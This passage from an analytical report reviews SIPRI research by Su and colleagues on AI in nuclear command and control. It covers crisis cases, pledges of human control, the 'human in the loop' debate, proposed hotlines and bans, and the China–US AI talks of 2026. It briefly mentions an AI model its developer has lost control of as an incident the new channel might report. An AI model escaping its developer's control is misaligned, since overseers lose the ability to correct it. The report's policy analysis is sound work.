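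Saalman qualifies this caveat by listing radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems that use AI for decision making and situational awareness. She draws on technical, media and industry reports as well as official ones. Launch on warning would require equipment of this kind, but her list doesn't show that China uses AI for that purpose. Such secondary reports can also confuse what a manufacturer advertises with what a military has in service.

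### The missile strikes of May 2025

Su and colleagues cite an example from the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistani targets, including the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had only 30–45 seconds to judge whether the missile fired at the base carried a nuclear warhead.

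In that time, officers would have had to detect the missile, work out where it was going, guess what it carried and tell someone with the authority to respond. They could have started a nuclear war by overestimating the threat, or lost part of Pakistan's nuclear command before responding if they underestimated it. Su and colleagues infer that Pakistan now has a significant incentive to use AI to speed up its nuclear response.

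Pakistan has a real incentive to use AI, though AI would solve only part of the problem. It could speed up detection and tracking, but any judgment about which warhead a missile carried would still be a guess. Pakistan would gain more from a command system that could survive a hit, because nobody would then have to decide within 45 seconds.

The figure comes from one political adviser, who spoke after the conflict and whose government had an interest in presenting India's strikes as reckless. Su and colleagues' source for the missiles' AI guidance is an article from a Pakistani research centre. The danger came mainly from the missile's speed, the short distance and the uncertainty about its warhead, all of which would have existed without AI. The case is best read as evidence of how little time leaders may have, and therefore why they might turn to AI.

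### Non-nuclear weapons that threaten nuclear forces

The last route in the October 2025 report is the use of AI outside nuclear forces. AI can make conventional missiles, drones, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons better at hitting what nuclear forces depend on. An attack on an early-warning satellite, for example, could leave a state unable to tell whether nuclear missiles are coming.

The attacker may not intend this, because many satellites, command posts and missiles serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Su and her co-authors found the same entanglement in the hunt for Chinese submarines. Yuan connects it to launch on warning, since a state that believes its nuclear weapons are under attack may feel it must use them or lose them. However, Yuan adds that specific Chinese views on how AI affects this problem are scarce.

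AI may also give weaker states a way to threaten stronger ones. Su and colleagues suggest that Japan, if it came to doubt American protection, might develop cyber and electronic weapons to disrupt an enemy's nuclear command. China and North Korea would probably see this as escalation. Su and colleagues offer little evidence that Japan plans to do this, so the example is best read as a hypothetical.

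Ukraine is a much stronger case, because the attacks have already happened. In 2024 and 2025 its AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. A state without nuclear weapons thus damaged parts of the world's largest nuclear force. In November 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine to put more emphasis on attacks from the air, explicitly including drones. Chernavskikh and Palayer read the change as a sign that Russia was concerned about Ukrainian drone attacks.

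Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which shows that such attacks don't automatically lead to nuclear war, at least when the target has a large arsenal that can absorb some losses. A smaller nuclear power that lost the same number of radars and bombers would have less left, and more reason to fear that the next strike would disarm it.

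## What governments have promised on AI and nuclear weapons, and what Su and co-authors propose

No international agreement deals specifically with AI in nuclear forces. Governments have added a sentence or two on the subject to documents about nuclear weapons or about military AI in general. In SIPRI's March 2025 paper, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan reviewed these documents to see what states had already promised and which rules for military AI could also work for nuclear weapons.

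### Rules for military AI, and whether they carry over

Su, Chernavskikh and Wan compared five documents: a Chinese position paper from 2021, a declaration that the United States opened for endorsement in 2023, a United Nations General Assembly resolution from December 2024, and the non-binding final texts of the first two summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM). They grouped the measures in these documents under awareness, responsibility, safety and security.

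Awareness measures include talks about risks and "red lines", meaning things that states say they will never do. All five documents include a red line on complying with international law. This red line adds little for nuclear weapons, because it is hard to imagine a lawful use of them. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called lawful use "extremely doubtful". The United States would presumably disagree, since it says its nuclear plans comply with international law. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan instead suggest red lines on how far AI may be integrated into nuclear forces.

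Training is a responsibility measure. Under the US declaration, states should train the people who operate military AI and the officials who approve its use. This measure also suits nuclear weapons, because a state can train its own officers without revealing its secrets. The training would have to cover the mistakes of trusting a faulty system and ignoring one that is right.

Safety measures include testing AI systems throughout their working lives. In civilian nuclear power, states follow common safety standards and review each other's work through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear-armed states can't do the same for nuclear weapons, partly because of their obligations under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which is meant to stop their spread. Each state would have to check its own data and software, or at most share the work with a close ally, as Britain and the United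 States can under a 1958 agreement.

The main security measure is keeping military AI away from terrorists. Nuclear-armed states share this aim, and since 2004 the UN Security Council has required all states to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists. But export controls, the usual tool, work poorly on software that anyone can download. In 2024 China's armed forces adapted a publicly available language model from Meta, an American company, for intelligence analysis.

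States can adopt measures they can carry out alone much more easily than measures that require looking inside another state's systems. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan propose two tiers. All nuclear-armed states would first promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, then agree on limits for particular systems, which they could update as the technology changed. The second tier is much harder, since states would have to tell each other where AI in nuclear systems worries them most.

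### Promises of human control

Governments have already made some progress on the first tier:

| Date | Who | What humans should control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Britain, France and the United States, in a paper for an NPT conference | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons |
| November 2023 | The United States and other states, 58 in all by November 2024, in the US declaration | No mention of nuclear weapons |
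| September 2024 | More than 60 states, including Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States, in the REAIM Blueprint for Action | Same wording as in 2022 |
| November 2024 | Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, at a meeting in Lima | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

The 2022 wording is much broader than the Biden–Xi statement. "Informing" a decision plausibly includes detecting an attack and advising the president, so humans would have to stay involved in both. Under the Biden–Xi statement, a state could leave both to AI as long as a leader made the final choice.

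China has accepted only the narrower version. It attended the REAIM summit of 9–10 September 2024 but did not endorse the Blueprint. (The March 2025 paper puts the summit in November in its main text, but its notes have the right date.)

The first version of the US declaration, from February 2023, also contained the 2022 wording. The United States removed that wording before the November launch, and an American official said that talks with allies had shown a need for "much more discussion". Su and colleagues give a more specific reason in their October 2025 report. In closed meetings, officials from states without nuclear weapons worried that a promise of human control might make it seem legitimate for humans to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders can't check what officials said in private, but some of these states have publicly made a similar objection to talks on "nuclear risk reduction", which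 they think make possessing nuclear weapons seem normal.

Russia has made no such promise, and was reportedly reluctant to negotiate one with the other four nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. In December 2024 the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that replacing humans in nuclear decisions was "currently impractical" because nobody had fully studied the technology. That is some reassurance for now, but his reason will no longer apply if the technology improves. India, Israel and North Korea have not taken a clear official position.

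### Why "human in the loop" is not enough

Officials often summarise these promises as keeping a "human in the loop", which roughly means that the system can't act without a person. In chapter 3 of the October 2025 report, Su and colleagues argue that the phrase doesn't specify what the person has to do, which they consider the most important detail.

A decision to use nuclear weapons depends on many earlier ones. In the United States, military commands nominate, check and select the targets. In India, a political council authorises nuclear use, and a separate executive council supplies it with information. Russia's nuclear doctrine refers to data on missile launches and to judgements about how serious a conventional attack is. AI could affect any of these steps. If a faulty system told Russia's president that missiles were on their way, he would still be "in the loop" when he ordered a response.

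Su and colleagues cite two researchers, Saltini and Pan, who say that without benchmarks, promises of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety." This goes a bit too far, since even the narrow promise rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, although that promise doesn't address automation bias.

Diplomats have gone into more detail about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. They have discussed these since 2014. According to a 2024 UN report, states think the operator should be able to limit a weapon's targets, area and time of use, change its mission, and switch it off. Not all of this would work for nuclear weapons. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so human control has to come earlier, when officers assess the warning and advise the leader.

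Governments don't agree on the terms even for conventional weapons:

- The United States mostly avoids the word "control". A Pentagon directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- Russia rejects the idea of "meaningful" control and considers it inappropriate to discuss forms and degrees of human involvement.
- Britain says that the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation.

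In May 2025, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz criticised the phrase "human in the loop" for suggesting that a person supervises a weapon continuously from launch to impact, which he said is nearly impossible in practice. He is right about many conventional missiles, which nobody steers after firing. His criticism matters less for nuclear weapons, because governments' promises are about what happens before launch. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions.

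Su and colleagues describe human judgement as a lower bar than human control. But judgement may be the better test for nuclear weapons, because an official with automation bias is formally in control but isn't exercising judgement.

Russia's objection is a bigger problem for Su and co-authors, because they want states to specify the forms and degrees of involvement that Russia refuses to discuss. Some analysts think Russia is keeping its options open in case AI gives it a military advantage.

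The report also doesn't really resolve the trade-off between making a commitment specific and getting many states to sign it. More than 60 states could endorse the REAIM Blueprint partly because it doesn't define "human control and involvement". A list of specific functions would mean more, but states would have to reveal more about their command systems to agree on it, and fewer would probably sign. Su and colleagues ask governments to write such a list but don't offer one.

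### What Su and colleagues propose

Most of the practical steps in Chapter 4 face the same two obstacles, verification and mistrust. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI software doesn't necessarily change how a weapon looks from outside. It is even harder to tell how much the software influenced a decision. In the March 2025 paper, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan concluded that states would practically never allow the access needed to check this in nuclear systems, even when cooperating.

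Su and colleagues suggest a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons as a concrete near-term goal. As far as they know, no state has such a weapon in operation, although Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. They add that the ban might have to cover every autonomous platform that could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise call its system conventional.

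They call the ban "easily achievable", which seems too optimistic. Earlier in the chapter they assume that blanket bans on capabilities are unlikely, because states want the advantages those capabilities bring. Russia would have to give up or redesign Poseidon, and a ban that covered dual-use platforms would affect drones that many armed forces want for conventional war. Verification would also be hard, since an inspector couldn't easily tell whether a drone could act autonomously.

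A ban on autonomous weapons would still be more realistic than keeping AI out of nuclear command. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic and wants China and the United States to agree on red lines instead. Su and colleagues would probably agree, since the ban they propose covers weapons, not every use of AI in command systems.

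Su and colleagues propose that states keep their AI but agree on rules for how they behave with it. Their models are two Soviet–American agreements, one from 1972 on incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities. Their examples of provocative activities include a test in which Australia, Britain and the United States used AI to process sonar data as a way to track Chinese submarines, and a Chinese satellite, thought to carry AI processors, photographing an American naval base.

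This avoids asking states to give up capabilities, but the examples don't suit the method very well. A ship's crew can see another ship coming too close, but not whether the other navy used AI to analyse its sonar data. Rules on how near an underwater drone may come to another country's vessels would be easier to enforce, though still difficult because the drones are hard to spot.

Su and colleagues suggest adapting existing crisis hotlines, and perhaps setting up new ones between pairs of states, to cover military operations that involve AI. They think India and Pakistan could particularly benefit. They point to the Moscow–Washington hotline and to a link for cyber incidents that the United States and Russia agreed on in 2013.

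Hotlines need almost no verification and don't require a state to give anything up. They do need some trust, because a government that hears "our drone malfunctioned" has to decide whether to believe it. They are also too slow for some emergencies. Pakistan could hardly have used one in the seconds it reportedly had to assess the Indian missile in May 2025. A hotline could help before such a strike, or afterwards, while both sides decide what to do next.

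**National declarations.** Each nuclear-armed state could publish its policy on AI in nuclear weapons and promise to use the technology safely. The UN Security Council could then endorse a joint declaration. Other states couldn't check whether a government was keeping its promise, but they could at least ask it about the published policy. This would be awkward for Israel, which doesn't officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

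**Existing forums.** Su and colleagues recommend working through REAIM and through Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND), an American initiative that brings together officials from more than 40 states. CEND includes nuclear-armed states from inside and outside the NPT, an advantage over talks among the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, which leave out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. But CEND works informally and is unlikely to reach a consensus.

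During 2025, Su and her co-authors became more pessimistic about creating a new forum just for AI and nuclear weapons. In March they wrote that one "could be a valuable step forwards". By October they considered it unrealistic, because relations between nuclear-armed states were poor and some were far ahead of others in military AI.

Domestic steps depend least on trust. A government could set stricter safety standards for AI in nuclear systems than for other military AI, much as the European Union's AI Act puts heavier duties on riskier civilian systems. It could also review its own nuclear systems for AI failures. These steps would do little to build confidence between states, since rivals might never learn of them, but could still prevent an accident.

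### The China–US talks of 2026

Su's most recent work on the subject is a SIPRI essay of 5 November 2026, written with Saalman, about talks between the two largest AI powers, the United States and China. It compares Xi's 2026 summits with Donald Trump to Xi's earlier meetings with Biden.

Biden and Xi discussed AI in 2023 and 2024 on the sidelines of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meetings. Trump went to Beijing in May 2026 specifically to meet Xi. China then announced a government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In September, Xi flew straight to Washington although the UN General Assembly was meeting in New York. Saalman and Su see this as a strong sign of how much Xi values direct talks, especially on trade and AI safety. But trade alone might have been enough reason for the trip.

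Diplomats dominated the Biden-era meetings, but in 2026 trade officials had a much larger role, and the heads of companies such as Apple, Meta and Nvidia joined the trip to Beijing. Saalman and Su think this change helped the two sides discuss more concrete measures. It also tied AI closely to trade. China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue on AI took place within the trade consultations, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a Chinese business news report from 24 September.

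The September summit produced plans for a channel to report AI incidents and for a follow-on technical dialogue. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal agreement. A day later, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced the dialogue would meet by November.

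It is unclear from public reports whether it did. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during that year's APEC summit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said this meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the presidents' meeting was not itself a technical dialogue, and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open afterwards.

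Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more decisions than the Biden–Xi statement, but "involved" is weaker than "control", because an officer who merely confirms a machine's recommendation is involved. The account also comes from one side's treasury secretary, in a television interview.

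The incident channel resembles the hotline that Su and colleagues had proposed eleven months earlier, but there is no evidence that their report led to it. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank IAPS, made a similar proposal for procedures to notify the other side of AI incidents. A group of American and Chinese security experts, whose work helps inform official talks, also urged both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

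The purposes differ too. Su and colleagues wanted hotlines for military operations involving AI, to keep each side from misreading what the other's forces were doing. Bessent described the 2026 channel as a way to warn of serious incidents involving either country's AI models, which could include a cyberattack or a model that its developer had lost control of. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If trade officials run it, they would have to pass any warning about nuclear forces to the military, which might have only minutes to act.
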